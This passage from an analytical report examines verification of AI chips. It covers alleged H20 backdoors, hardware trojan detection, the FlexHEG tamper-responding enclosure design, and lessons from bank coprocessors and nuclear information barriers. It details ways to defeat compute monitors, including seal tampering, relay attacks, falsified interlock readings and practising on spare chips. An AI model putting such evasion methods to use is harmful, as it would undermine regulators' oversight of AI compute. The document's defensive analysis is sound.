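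Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with state television, made the most detailed technical case on 9 August. Its *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025) describes a hidden circuit in the H20's power management that could cut the chip's power or make its voltage unstable. A maker could, for example, set chips sold to China to stop after 500 hours. In another version, altered firmware would check the chip's location or licence before letting it start.

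Engineers could build these things, but the article reports no inspection of an H20. It also presents CNAS's 2024 proposals for governing chips as a mechanism the United States had designed, but CNAS is a think tank that recommends policy to governments. CNAS did find that chips already had many of the necessary features. Secure boot, for instance, would help a maker enforce a licence check, but a chip can have secure boot without the check.

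A few days later, Reuters revealed that US officials had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips, Schneider and Zhang recount in *H20 Hate From Official China*. The devices were meant to catch smugglers and were separate from the functions of Nvidia's chips, so they are not evidence of a backdoor in the H20. But they do show that the US government was willing to track exported hardware without telling the buyer.

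### Nvidia's answer

Nvidia replied at once that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August, in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it argued that they never should. It called a built-in switch "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because it would be a single point of failure that the owner could not remove. It compared the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It does not object to monitoring software that customers choose to use and control themselves.

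This argument is strong against a shutdown function but weaker against a location check that cannot stop the chip. Nvidia's distinction between optional software and imposed controls has also become harder to maintain since November 2026, when the company told foreign neoclouds that they would have to run Fleet Intelligence.

The denial is some evidence that the H20 has no backdoor, because Nvidia had a lot to lose by lying. It expected to sell hundreds of thousands more of the chips in China, and the discovery of a backdoor would probably have ended those sales and frightened customers elsewhere. But a company would have issued the same denial if it were under a secret government order, or if its managers did not know that an employee or supplier had added a backdoor.

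### What followed

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that the CAC had asked Nvidia for documents without opening a formal cybersecurity review, and that the summons was not a penalty under Chinese law. The CAC had opened such a review of the American memory maker Micron in March 2023. Micron failed it less than two months later, and some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove the company's products.

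The pressure on the H20 was less formal. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, demanded "convincing security proofs" from Nvidia (GCN's *China media questions safety of Nvidia H20 chips*). Authorities also sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government and national security work (Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025)). China then quietly blocked sales of the chip, and Nvidia's chief executive said the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen to zero (Tech Newsday's *Chinese customs blocks Nvidia’s H200 imports, sources say*).

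The suspicion extended to the H200, a chip about six times as powerful as the H20, which Washington began to license for sale to China in January 2026. The licences required the chips to pass through the United States so that the government could collect 25% of the revenue. TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said officials in Beijing feared tampering during that stop. By mid-May about ten Chinese companies had American approval, but none had received a chip.

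According to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), the first H200 deliveries to China came in August under case-by-case import licences. Several large internet companies eventually obtained about 10,000 chips each. In November, around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, but did not explain why (Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

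Security was probably only part of Beijing's motive. Reuters attributes the import restrictions to a wish to depend less on American technology. Schneider and Zhang suggest that Chinese security agencies distrusted foreign chips on principle, while officials in charge of industry wanted more customers for Huawei. Diplomats had a reason to belittle the H20, because they could then avoid offering Washington anything for it. But Beijing let some companies have thousands of H200s, so it evidently considered the risk acceptable for some uses.

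### What a buyer would be looking for

A hardware trojan is an unwanted circuit, or a harmful change to a circuit, that someone adds during a chip's design or manufacture. It typically has a trigger, which responds to some condition, and a payload, which does the damage. In Yuyuan Tantian's example, the trigger is a counter reaching 500 hours and the payload is the loss of power. The chip's designer, a company that supplied part of the design, or the factory could add a trojan. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the H200 for Nvidia, so a buyer would have to consider both companies.

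Some of the functions that China alleged would be much easier to detect or block than others, even without opening the chip.

| Suspected function | What it would need | What the buyer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the chip's location | A message leaving the data centre | Record or block outgoing traffic |
| Shutdown by remote command | A message entering the data centre | Keep the servers off outside networks |
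| Shutdown after a set time | A counter inside the chip | Run some chips for longer than the rest, as a warning |
| Shutdown through an update | New firmware or a new driver that the owner installs | Delay updates, and try them on a few servers first |

A Chinese company that runs its own data centre could therefore do a lot to counter tracking, but less to counter a hidden timer, which could stop the chip without any outside contact.

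Testing a chip's behaviour is the cheapest way to look for a trojan, but it works only if the test happens to set off the trigger. A two-week test would not reveal a 500-hour timer, which takes three weeks to run out. A secret number would be harder still to find. If the trigger were one particular 64-bit value, a tester who tried a billion values per second could need

2<sup>64</sup> ÷ 10<sup>9</sup> per second ≈ 1.8 × 10<sup>10</sup> seconds, or about 585 years

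Engineers can also compare the suspect chip with one they know is clean, looking for small differences in power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions. A trojan affects these even before it is triggered. But a trojan of 1,000 transistors would be only one part in 80 million of a chip the size of the H100, and ordinary manufacturing differences between two clean chips could easily hide its effect. Measuring one small area at a time makes the effect easier to detect.

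The buyer would also need a chip without the trojan for comparison. If Nvidia had put the trojan in every H20, comparing two of them would not reveal it. Comparing an H20 with a related chip sold in America might expose a circuit found only in the H20, but would miss one that Nvidia had put in both.

### Photographing the circuits

The most direct method is to remove the chip's layers, photograph the circuits with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the design files. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) publicly tested this method in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, using the original design files and four chips from successive manufacturing generations, known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres.

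The researchers could not add trojans to finished chips, so one side made small changes to the design files in 40 places. The other side compared the chips with the files and found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features. The method also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells (the small blocks from which designers build a chip's logic), or about one per 3,000 cells.

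These are good results, especially since a working trojan would probably alter several cells, giving inspectors several chances to notice it. But an AI accelerator is much harder to inspect, because its features are far smaller than the 28-nanometre chip's and there are vastly more of them. If it had two billion cells, the same false alarm rate would produce about 670,000 false alarms, and someone would have to examine each one.

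Puschner and colleagues also trusted the design files. Their method can catch a factory that secretly changes a customer's design, but the CAC suspected the designer. If Nvidia had included a shutdown circuit in the design, the chip would match the files. To find it, inspectors would have to work out what every part of the design was for. Nvidia would have to give them its most valuable secrets, which would be useful to Huawei, and Washington would probably not allow that.

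Imaging also destroys the chip, so the buyer has to judge the remaining chips from a sample. If a fraction *p* of the chips contain a trojan, the chance that a random sample of *n* chips includes none of them is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

A trojan in the original design would be in every chip (*p* = 1), so the buyer would need to destroy only one. If someone had altered only 1% of the chips, the buyer would have to destroy about 300 to have a 95% chance of including an altered one. The 1% case is more relevant to Beijing's fear about the H200's stop in the United States. But anyone who tampered with a shipment there would more likely add a part to the circuit board than change the silicon, and inspectors could look for an added part without destroying the chip.

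### Why updates weaken the result

Even if inspectors could examine every circuit in the H20 and found no trojan, Nvidia could still change how the chip behaved by signing new firmware. AI chips have circuits that lower their voltage and slow them down to avoid overheating, and firmware controls many such functions. A new version could use these circuits, which the inspectors would have correctly judged harmless, to slow or stop the chip for another reason.

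Nvidia has changed the speed of products after selling them. In 2022, for example, a new driver lifted the company's limit on cryptocurrency mining. A driver could also make a card slower. Yuyuan Tantian makes a similar point about CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Developers have to install updates to get CUDA's newest features, and an update could activate a hidden function. The article gives no example of Nvidia doing this, but the weakness exists even if no one has used it.

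Attestation would help the buyer only a little. If inspectors approved one version of the firmware in March and Nvidia released another in June, an honest attestation would show that the chip was running the June version, but not what that version did. The buyer could refuse the update, but would then go without any security fixes it contained. If the buyer installed it and later had doubts, rollback protection might prevent a return to the March version, because it blocks old firmware whether an attacker or the owner tries to install it.

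Publishing the firmware's source code would be a better remedy, but outsiders would have to review every update. A chip could also require both the maker and the buyer to sign new firmware, so that neither could change it alone. This would protect the buyer from an unwanted update, but it would also let a smuggler refuse one that added a location check.

### Would an open mechanism be easier to trust?

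American industry groups fear that a tracking law would make foreign suspicion worse. The Semiconductor Industry Association warns in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) that requiring unproven features by law could undermine global trust in American chips. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, expects Chinese companies to advertise their products as "tracking-free". He considers allies' worries about American technology unfounded but thinks they would still reduce American sales. He also objects, in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, that a later version of the bill raised the possibility of checking what work the chips were doing. He would rather give the export-control agency more money and staff.

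The H20 dispute partly supports the industry's position. Geopolitechs identifies American plans for location checks as the CAC's key reason for getting involved, so the proposal did harm before Congress had passed anything. But Nvidia was already under suspicion while no law required tracking and the company denied having any, so keeping such functions out of its chips did not protect it.

CAIS Action Fund replies that a backdoor is hidden and undocumented, whereas a location check would be public and under the owner's control. It quotes Nvidia's statement that software features controlled by the user "are not hardware backdoors". Buyers could at least read a published check's code, record its messages and confirm that it sent nothing else, which is far easier than searching 80 billion transistors for a circuit that may not exist.

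This is a good argument for publishing any mechanism that governments require, but a buyer who has examined the published check still cannot rule out a second, secret one. The Action Fund's plan to add the check through a software update also shows that the maker can add functions to a chip after selling it, which is part of what worries Beijing.

In *Why the U.S. Chip Security Act raises alarms*, a commentary for CGTN, Durdu argues that the trackers US officials hid in shipments show that a government can enforce export controls without building surveillance into the chip. Buyers could find and remove a separate tracker much more easily than a hidden circuit, but smugglers could too.

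Buyers who cannot rule out a hidden switch can limit the harm it could do by keeping the chips out of sensitive work. Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security suggested that people in sensitive posts use domestic chips and operating systems, and the later notices about the H20 were strictest for government work. A company that trains chatbots might lose weeks of work if its chips stopped. Nvidia also lists MRI machines and air-traffic radar among the uses of its chips, and a shutdown there could endanger lives.

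## FlexHEG and tamper-responding enclosures

TEE.fail worked because a server's owner could reach its memory, and China distrusted the H20 partly because a buyer could not check what Nvidia had built. A proposal called FlexHEG, short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", is meant to solve both problems. A small processor beside each AI chip would check the chip's work, and anyone could inspect the processor's published design. The chip and processor would sit in a sealed enclosure that erases their secrets when someone breaks in. Banks have long kept secret keys in such enclosures, which provides some evidence of how well they resist attack.

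### The processor and its place on the data path

The guarantee processor, which does the checking, could simply sign statements about the chip's work for the owner to show to a regulator or customer. It could also enforce rules by blocking any job that broke one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) would let the power to change the rules rest with anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. The processor might also stop the chip after, for example, three months without an approved update. FlexHEG would then have much of the power of a licensed off-switch and much of the same risk of takeover.

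Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Each guarantee processor would count the operations behind every result its chip produced, and send the total with the result to the next chip. The last processor could then sign a statement that the finished model's training stayed under the limit, without revealing the exact total or anything else about the model.

The counting is difficult because the same work can be counted twice. If chip A does 10 units of work and sends its result to chips B and C, and each of them adds 5 units, both will report a total of 15 to chip D. Adding the two reports gives 30, but the chips have done only 20 units of work. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the design, listed an efficient way to avoid this double counting among its open questions.

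The processor also needs access to the real data. Each chip in a large training run may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication, so the processor has to track how data moves between chips. FlexHEG would therefore put a component called an interlock on the chip's data path, where everything entering or leaving the chip has to pass through it. The interlock would encrypt outgoing data so that only approved chips could read it. Petrie and Aarne estimated how much work adding an interlock would take at three places on an H100.

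| Connection | Data per second | Encryption work, as a share of the chip's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its memory | About 3,000 GB | About 11% |
| Fast links to nearby chips | 900 GB | About 3% |
| Link towards the wider network | 128 GB | About 0.5% |

An interlock close to the chip could monitor the most data but would have to be extremely fast. Petrie and Aarne think the best place to start is the network interface controller, which connects an accelerator to the rest of the data centre. It already sits on a data path, and companies other than the chip's maker can supply it. But it does not carry the traffic on the fast links, so an interlock there would have to read some information from the accelerator's memory, and a skilled attacker might be able to falsify those readings. The guarantee processor could check for fraud by redoing a random sample of the chip's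 calculations. Petrie and Aarne would like it to have about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell chip for this purpose.

### When someone opens the enclosure

The enclosure's walls would contain a fine conductive mesh. Cutting or drilling the mesh changes its electrical properties, which a circuit inside measures continuously. Other sensors would watch for lasers, radiation, odd voltages and sudden temperature changes. A battery would keep them running when the server was unplugged, and if the battery also failed, the enclosure would react as if someone had opened it.

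The enclosure's basic reaction to tampering is to erase all secrets, including the key that signs the processor's statements. An owner who broke in could no longer produce believable reports, and the regulator would notice that the reports had stopped. But the owner would still have a working AI chip.

To stop owners who do not mind being caught, FlexHEG's designers suggest that the enclosure permanently disable the chip when it detects tampering. It could set thousands of one-way switches spread throughout the chip's circuits, overload the chip with stored electricity, or ignite a reactive material on its surface. The switches would require a new chip design, but engineers could add the electrical overload mechanism to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues would keep the sensors and the destruction mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could destroy chips remotely.

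A simpler enclosure could do without the battery by deriving the secret key from the electrical quirks of the mesh, so that damaging the mesh would also destroy the key. But deriving the key can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. Destroying the key also would not disable the chip unless the chip needed it to decrypt something essential, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker would have to obtain that firmware only once, perhaps from a disloyal employee, to unlock every chip.

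### What the enclosure adds to attestation

FlexHEG would mainly improve protection against physical theft of keys, as in TEE.fail. The accelerator's memory would be inside the enclosure, and an attempt to reach that memory should erase the key before the attacker could read it. The main processor that TEE.fail attacked would need the same protection, or the verifier would have to stop relying on that processor's reports.

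FlexHEG would also close a gap that an owner can exploit without stealing a key. A TEE can prove which software ran inside it, but the owner can run a forbidden job outside the TEE and not report it. An interlock would monitor both jobs. It would also be harder to evade than a monitoring program such as Fleet Intelligence, which an owner can alter or remove. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that describes a similar design, argues that there are many cheap ways to undermine monitoring unless protection is built into the hardware.

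The enclosure would protect less against a relay attack, because the attacker doesn't have to open the chip that answers. Encrypted links between guarantee processors would help show which device sent a message, but a regulator would still need a timed reply to know roughly where the device was.

The designers concede that early versions would fall well short of the full design. Physical security might consist of locks, tamper-evident seals, simple sensors and cameras, and one modified network controller might monitor a whole server. The designers have also become less confident about the enclosure. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether a state could defeat the best existing enclosures. A year later, Petrie and Aarne wrote that states probably could, though they could not estimate the cost per device.

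Prototypes have tested only some of these ideas. A proof of concept announced in 2024 used off-the-shelf parts costing less than $5,000 per unit, mostly for the AI processor, and its designers did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. Another prototype, which existed by April 2025, measured a chip's power use in fine detail from outside. It can help show what a monitor could learn about the chip's work, but not whether an enclosure would keep an attacker out.

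### A coprocessor that resisted physical attack

The best evidence for strong enclosures comes from the IBM 4758, a card costing about $4,000 that banks used to protect the keys behind customers' PINs. University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* explains how its defences developed. Early security modules were metal boxes that erased their secrets when someone lifted the lid, but an attacker could drill through the lid instead. Makers then filled the boxes with hard resin, but an attacker left alone with one for a few minutes could scrape the resin away with a knife. IBM then wound a fine wire around the electronics inside the resin, so that scraping would break the wire and erase the keys.

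The 4758 replaced the wire with four overlapping zigzag conductors in a plastic sheet, embedded in a material so similar that an attacker would struggle to tell them apart. Very cold memory chips can hold data for minutes after losing power, so the card erased its keys if it became too cold. It also had a radiation sensor, and metal shielding to reduce the signals that leak from a working computer. It was the first device of its type to reach the highest level of the US government's standard for tamper resistance, and as of 2001, nobody was known to have defeated its physical protection.

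That year, researchers at the University of Cambridge showed that a bank insider with 20 minutes' access, a $995 circuit board and two days of computing could obtain secret keys through the card's ordinary command interface. The certificate remained valid because it had never covered the banking software that provided this interface. IBM corrected the software in February 2002, more than a year after the researchers first warned it about this type of attack. Arnold (2002), writing for IBM on a security mailing list, said nobody had reported a real attack using the method.

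A well-made enclosure can hold for years, which is encouraging for FlexHEG. Petrie and Aarne knew of four devices with the top rating in 2025, made by IBM and Private Machines, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. But a guarantee processor would have a much more complicated job than IBM's card, and the flexibility that makes FlexHEG attractive to governments also gives it a larger attack surface. The processor would receive new rules, descriptions of training runs, and messages from thousands of other processors, and a mistake in handling any of them could let an owner cheat without touching the enclosure.

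### Terminals and seals that failed in minutes

Cheaper devices have done much worse. In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) examined two models of payment terminal widely used in British shops. Both had passed Visa's security evaluation, which was meant to ensure that no attack costing less than $25,000 and taking less than ten hours could compromise a terminal unnoticed. The researchers bought terminals online for under $20 each. After some practice, they could use something like a paperclip or a needle to install a wiretap in minutes and read customers' card details and PINs. They repeated the attack on a terminal in a London shop for a BBC programme without setting off its tamper detection.

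Most of the individual protections worked. The terminals' switches and meshes guarded the bank's secret keys fairly well, but the card sent its data to the terminal over a poorly protected connection, which also carried the PIN unencrypted. An engineer familiar with a closely related product said that the teams designing each part had received no guidance on how it fitted into the system's overall security. Drimer and colleagues recommended that every such system have a short public document listing the threats, the protections and the data that crosses each boundary.

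FlexHEG could fail in the same way if the enclosure protected the guarantee processor but an attacker could alter the measurements on their way to it, so the position of the interlock matters a great deal. The incentives are similar too. A shop bought a terminal that was meant to protect the shop's customers. A company would likewise buy an enclosure that mainly protected other people, so it would have little reason to pay for a better one than the rules required.

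Seals, which FlexHEG's early versions might use, have an even worse record. A research team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, defeated every seal in one round of tests. The attacks took four minutes on average and ranged from three seconds to two hours. In most of them, the team opened the seal, closed it again and repaired the damage. Expensive seals were hardly better, since each extra dollar added less than a second to the attack.

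The team studied a large part of the market for seals. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia) covered 94 seals, and *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) added 198 more. The seals' prices varied by a factor of 10,000. The laboratory found overall that almost anyone could obtain the tools and supplies needed to defeat them.

Petrie and Aarne accept that attackers can beat some seals, but argue that an owner would struggle to do this unnoticed to a large share of a data centre's accelerators. Cameras and surprise inspections would make it harder still, if the regulator controls the recordings and the inspectors know what a repaired seal looks like. The owner's workload would also depend on how many chips share a seal.

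### Why an AI server is harder to seal

IBM's card was a small device that could sit in a solid block of resin. An AI accelerator gives off far more heat, up to 1,200 watts for one of Nvidia's B200 chips, and all of it has to get out through the enclosure. If the wall lies directly on the chip, the temperature difference across it is

Δ*T* = *q* × *L* / (*k* × *A*)

where *q* is the heat in watts, *L* the thickness of the wall, *k* how well its material conducts heat, and *A* the area of the chip. Petrie and colleagues worked this out for a 700-watt chip of 820 square millimetres under two centimetres of copper, one of the best conductors:

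700 × 0.02 ÷ (401 × 0.00082) ≈ 43 °C

In a room at 20 °C, the chip would run at a little over 60 °C, which is acceptable. A 1,200-watt chip of the same size would run at over 90 °C, so the wall would have to be thinner or the chip larger. Alternatively, the cooling system could go inside the enclosure too. Air could flow through a metal foam that leaves no straight path for a tool, or a sealed loop of liquid could pass its heat to a second loop outside. Either would work in principle, but the openings and pipes would create new places to attack.

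Cables cause a similar problem. A bank's coprocessor needs only a modest connection to its computer, while an AI chip exchanges hundreds of gigabytes a second with its neighbours through dense and delicate links. An enclosure around one chip has to let these links through and encrypt the data they carry. A larger enclosure could keep many of the links inside, but it would have to be opened more often for repairs.

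Those repairs are frequent. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or nearly nine times a day. Hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Not every fault requires someone to open a server, but technicians who open one have an excellent opportunity to tamper with it. Criminals have already posed as service engineers to reach payment terminals.

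The table shows the tradeoff for a data centre with 100,000 chips, assuming that each chip has a 5% chance of needing repair in a year and that one person can defeat each enclosure's seal in four minutes, the average time Los Alamos found.

| Enclosure around | Chips inside | Chance of needing repair within a year | Work to open every seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 1 | 5% | 278 days |
| A server tray | 4 | 19% | 69 days |
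| A full rack | 72 | 98% | 4 days |

Sealing whole racks would be quickest to introduce, but inspectors would have to attend repairs to almost every rack each year, and a cheating owner could open them all in less than a week. Sealing each chip is far more secure, but engineers would need to design an enclosure for every type of chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips in larger enclosures so that each group of chips could keep working after a few fail.

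False alarms are expensive if the enclosure destroys the chip it protects. If one enclosure in 1,000 mistakenly destroyed its chip each year, a data centre with 100,000 separately sealed chips would lose 100 a year, worth about $3.75 million at $37,500 each. That is only a thousandth of what the chips cost, and an owner could insure against it. Many false alarms at once would be a greater danger. Chips warm up and cool down as jobs start and stop, so the temperature sensors must tolerate large changes, and a fault in the building's cooling could affect thousands of enclosures at once. Batteries bought in the same year might also fail at about the same time.

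An intruder could try to cause such an event deliberately. Keeping the destruction mechanism off the network would stop the intruder from triggering it directly, but might not help if the intruder controlled the building's cooling or power. Petrie and colleagues therefore require that nobody be able to trigger the tamper response on a large scale. Erasing only the keys would limit the damage, because an inspector could check the chips and issue new keys. But an owner who had broken in on purpose would still have usable chips.

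### An attacker with a laboratory and spare chips

A thief who steals one bank coprocessor has only one chance to open it, but a state with 10,000 AI chips could ruin 200 of them for practice. A talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) raised this problem for FlexHEG, warning that attackers with enough time to image or modify a chip can copy its design and extract its secrets.

Opening a single enclosure might also compromise more than one chip. In the encryption scheme that Petrie and Aarne outline, each chip uses the same key for everything it sends to a group of partners. An attacker who opened one enclosure without losing its secrets could read what the partners were sending and forge messages from them to others. The designers suggest that the processors occasionally sign their traffic with their private keys to make forgery harder.

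FlexHEG's designers want to publish everything so that rival states can trust it. This is probably right for the guarantee processor, since a buyer like China fears hidden backdoors most. But a published diagram of the enclosure's sensors would save this attacker part of the work, and the enclosure would have to keep out an attacker who had the diagram. Makers of the best enclosures publish little about how they work, and Petrie and Aarne think this is because physical security favours the attacker more than cryptography does.

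Time is also a constraint. The designers wanted FlexHEG ready for large data centres by 2027. They estimated that a retrofitted version could take two to four years if it fitted easily into existing servers. A version built into new chips would displace older chips from frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer started work. Even if Nvidia had started in April 2025, this would not happen until some time between the end of 2028 and early 2033.

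Until then, a state could avoid the enclosure by using chips that never had one. Retrofitting also gives someone the chance to divert ordinary accelerators between the chip factory and the workshop that seals them. Diverted chips would be useless if each accelerator were cryptographically paired with its guarantee processor so that neither worked without the other, but the chip's maker would have to build in this pairing.

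## What experts would have to verify: the example of nuclear arms control

FlexHEG's designers want rival states to trust the same sealed processor. Nuclear weapons laboratories have worked on a similar problem since around 1990, because inspectors who check another country's warheads need a measuring instrument that both countries can trust. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that after almost thirty years of research there was still no widely accepted instrument. But the laboratories did work out what each side has to check, and much of that applies to AI chips.

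### One instrument for two rivals

Suppose a treaty requires a country to dismantle a warhead in front of foreign inspectors. The inspectors want evidence that the sealed container holds a warhead. A radiation detector could provide some evidence, because plutonium gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies. But the full measurement would also reveal the amount and configuration of the nuclear material. Nuclear states keep these details secret, and showing them to a country without nuclear weapons would breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

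The usual proposal is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement, compares it with criteria both sides have accepted, and displays only a pass or a fail. The host has to confirm that the device leaks no secrets, a process arms-control engineers call certification. The inspectors have to confirm that the result reflects what is in the container, which is called authentication. Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, reduces both processes to testing whether the equipment does everything the parties agreed on and nothing else.

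Both concerns have come up with AI chips. China's complaint about the H20 involved certification, since the buyer feared that the chip had extra functions that served a foreign government. TEE.fail demonstrated a failure of authentication, in which the verifier accepted statements unrelated to what the machine was running.

The two processes conflict because each side wants to be the last to examine the device in private. If the inspectors go last, the host may fear that they have added a hidden transmitter. If the host goes last, the inspectors may fear a hidden switch that produces a pass on demand. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) proposes a solution. The two sides design the device together, and the host examines several identical copies. The inspectors then pick one copy at random to use and take one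 or more others home to take apart. The host has approved every copy, so it doesn't mind which one they use. But a host who wants to cheat has to rig copies without knowing which will be used and which will be taken apart.

Suppose the host rigs *r* of *n* copies. The inspectors use one and examine *m* others, and they always recognise a rigged copy when they take it apart. The chance that they use a rigged copy and discover nothing is

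(*r* / *n*) × C(*n* − *r*, *m*) / C(*n* − 1, *m*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The table gives the results for ten copies.

| Copies the host rigs | Inspectors examine one | Inspectors examine three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 18% | 13% |
| 5 | 28% | 6% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% |

Examining more copies helps against a host who rigs several but not against one who rigs a single copy, because if that copy is in use, all the others are clean. Only making more copies would reduce the 10% chance, and the host would have to check and guard each of them. MacArthur and colleagues admit that how to carry out random selection in practice is not well understood. They also leave aside countries that don't want the agreement to work, an exclusion that a regulator dealing with smugglers can't make.

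### What Britain and Norway tried

In 2007 Britain and Norway began building an information barrier, the first time that a nuclear state and a non-nuclear state had collaborated on such research. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), a paper that the two governments submitted to a UN conference, describes the first version. Each country built a prototype from the joint design, with a radiation detector and a box of ordinary commercial electronics. A green light meant that the container held enough of the declared material, and a red light meant that it did not. The box then deleted the measurement.

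The designers divided the electronics into simple modules. Before an inspection, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any module, then take the old one and examine it. After the inspection, they could examine every module except the one that processed the data. That exception protects the host's secrets, but a dishonest host would be most likely to hide a switch in that module.

The two countries tested the prototypes in Norway in June 2009, during a mock dismantlement of a bomb. They swapped roles, so Norwegians played the nuclear state and Britons the inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for plutonium. The barrier showed a green light all four times the inspectors used it, and they reported high confidence that the declared objects had gone through the whole process.

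However, the host supplied the equipment, and the participants only pretended to authenticate and certify it. Norway and the United Kingdom also did not report any random choice between complete units. The exercise therefore showed that the barrier worked when the host was honest, but provided little evidence of whether it would work if the host cheated. Smaller problems affected both sides. Some seals peeled off painted walls, and the inspectors sometimes outnumbered the hosts and could have taken measurements unsupervised.

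A later exercise, in Britain in December 2010, was less encouraging. This time Norway inspected, and the hosts had instructions to put security first. They would not provide building plans or explain how the warhead container was made, so the inspectors could not judge whether the seals would hold or whether the host could fool the detector. The inspectors left without a full understanding of the site. AI companies also treat the layout of their data centres as confidential, so a regulator might have the same difficulty judging whether an owner could relay a signal or bypass a monitor.

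By 2014 the barrier could measure real plutonium in a laboratory. To learn which kind of code was easier to authenticate, the team had also written the barrier's software twice, once in a high-level language and once in assembly code, which is much closer to the instructions that the processor carries out. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a follow-up paper, still describes the barrier as a research tool that would be challenging to use in a real inspection. Because the team published the algorithm, *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier* (Reistad, Syed and colleagues, 2019) could analyse how robust it was.

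The hardest problem, which remained unsolved, was establishing that the first object was a genuine warhead. A green light shows that the container holds the declared material, but a host could put plutonium in a container without a warhead. The researchers call this the "initialization problem", and inspectors must solve it before it makes sense to follow the object through the process. A registry of AI chips has the same weakness. If a company uses a stolen key to enrol an ordinary computer as an accelerator, every later check will confirm that the computer is still there.

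### A processor from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser attribute the long failure to a lack of trust in the electronics. Earlier designers had praised simplicity, but most built their barriers from complex parts, including one that ran Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser built theirs around an Apple IIe, a computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, has 4,237 transistors, while Nvidia's H100 has about 19 million times as many.

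The 6502 is too limited to hide much, and hobbyists have photographed it and reconstructed its circuits transistor by transistor. Its designers in the 1970s also had no reason to plant a backdoor for a type of warhead inspection that did not yet exist. In tests with a mock warhead, the Apple detected subtle differences between radiation sources within two to three minutes.

The same approach would not work for most AI monitoring. The Apple needs about 50 microseconds to record each gamma ray, so it can handle at most 20,000 a second. A FlexHEG interlock on an H100's fast links would have to encrypt 900 GB a second. An old processor might be fast enough for a task such as approving a licence once a day, but faster and less transparent parts would still have to carry out its decision.

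Other researchers have tried to avoid trusted digital electronics. Philippe and d'Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, propose passive sensors that need no secret keys, which attackers might extract. *Passive high explosive neutron inspection (PHENIX)* describes an information barrier with analogue circuits. Neither method has an obvious equivalent for counting a chip's operations, because those operations are themselves digital.

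### Seven things to establish

For an AI chip, experts would have to establish at least the following.

| What experts would have to establish | Evidence that would count |
|---|---|
| Which attackers the monitor must withstand | A published statement of their budget, time and physical access |
| The design is correct | Open plans, independent reviews, and proofs for the most critical parts |
| The chips match the design | Comparisons of randomly chosen chips with the plans |
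| The firmware matches the published code | Outsiders who compile the code and get an identical file |
| The keys are in safe hands | Independent witnesses when the maker creates them, and a full account of any copies |
| Skilled attackers fail | Published results from paid teams with full documentation and many spare chips |
| Someone can repair the system after a break | A plan with deadlines, which the regulator and owners have rehearsed |

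Some of this evidence already exists for parts of today's chips, but there is no AI chip for which outsiders have all of it.

### The attacker and the design

Chipmakers publish threat models, but Intel's and AMD's exclude the physical attacks that an owner can carry out. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* calls for a mechanism that can resist tampering even by states. Neither approach gives experts much to test. A testable claim might be that an owner with 10,000 chips, $10 million and three years could not falsify the reports of more than 100 chips without leaving visible damage.

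To decide whom to suspect, Brotz counts equipment as supplied by whichever party last had sole control of it, even if that party bought it from an ordinary manufacturer. By this rule, a regulator should treat an accelerator as supplied by the owner once the owner has had sole control of it in its data centre. The regulator should then authenticate the accelerator again before relying on its reports, even if it has a certificate from Nvidia's factory.

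Experts would need to take particular care in verifying mechanisms designed for other purposes. The H100 already has operation counters, and using them would be the cheapest way to meter training. Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest owner, because they were designed for debugging and software can reach them through the firmware.

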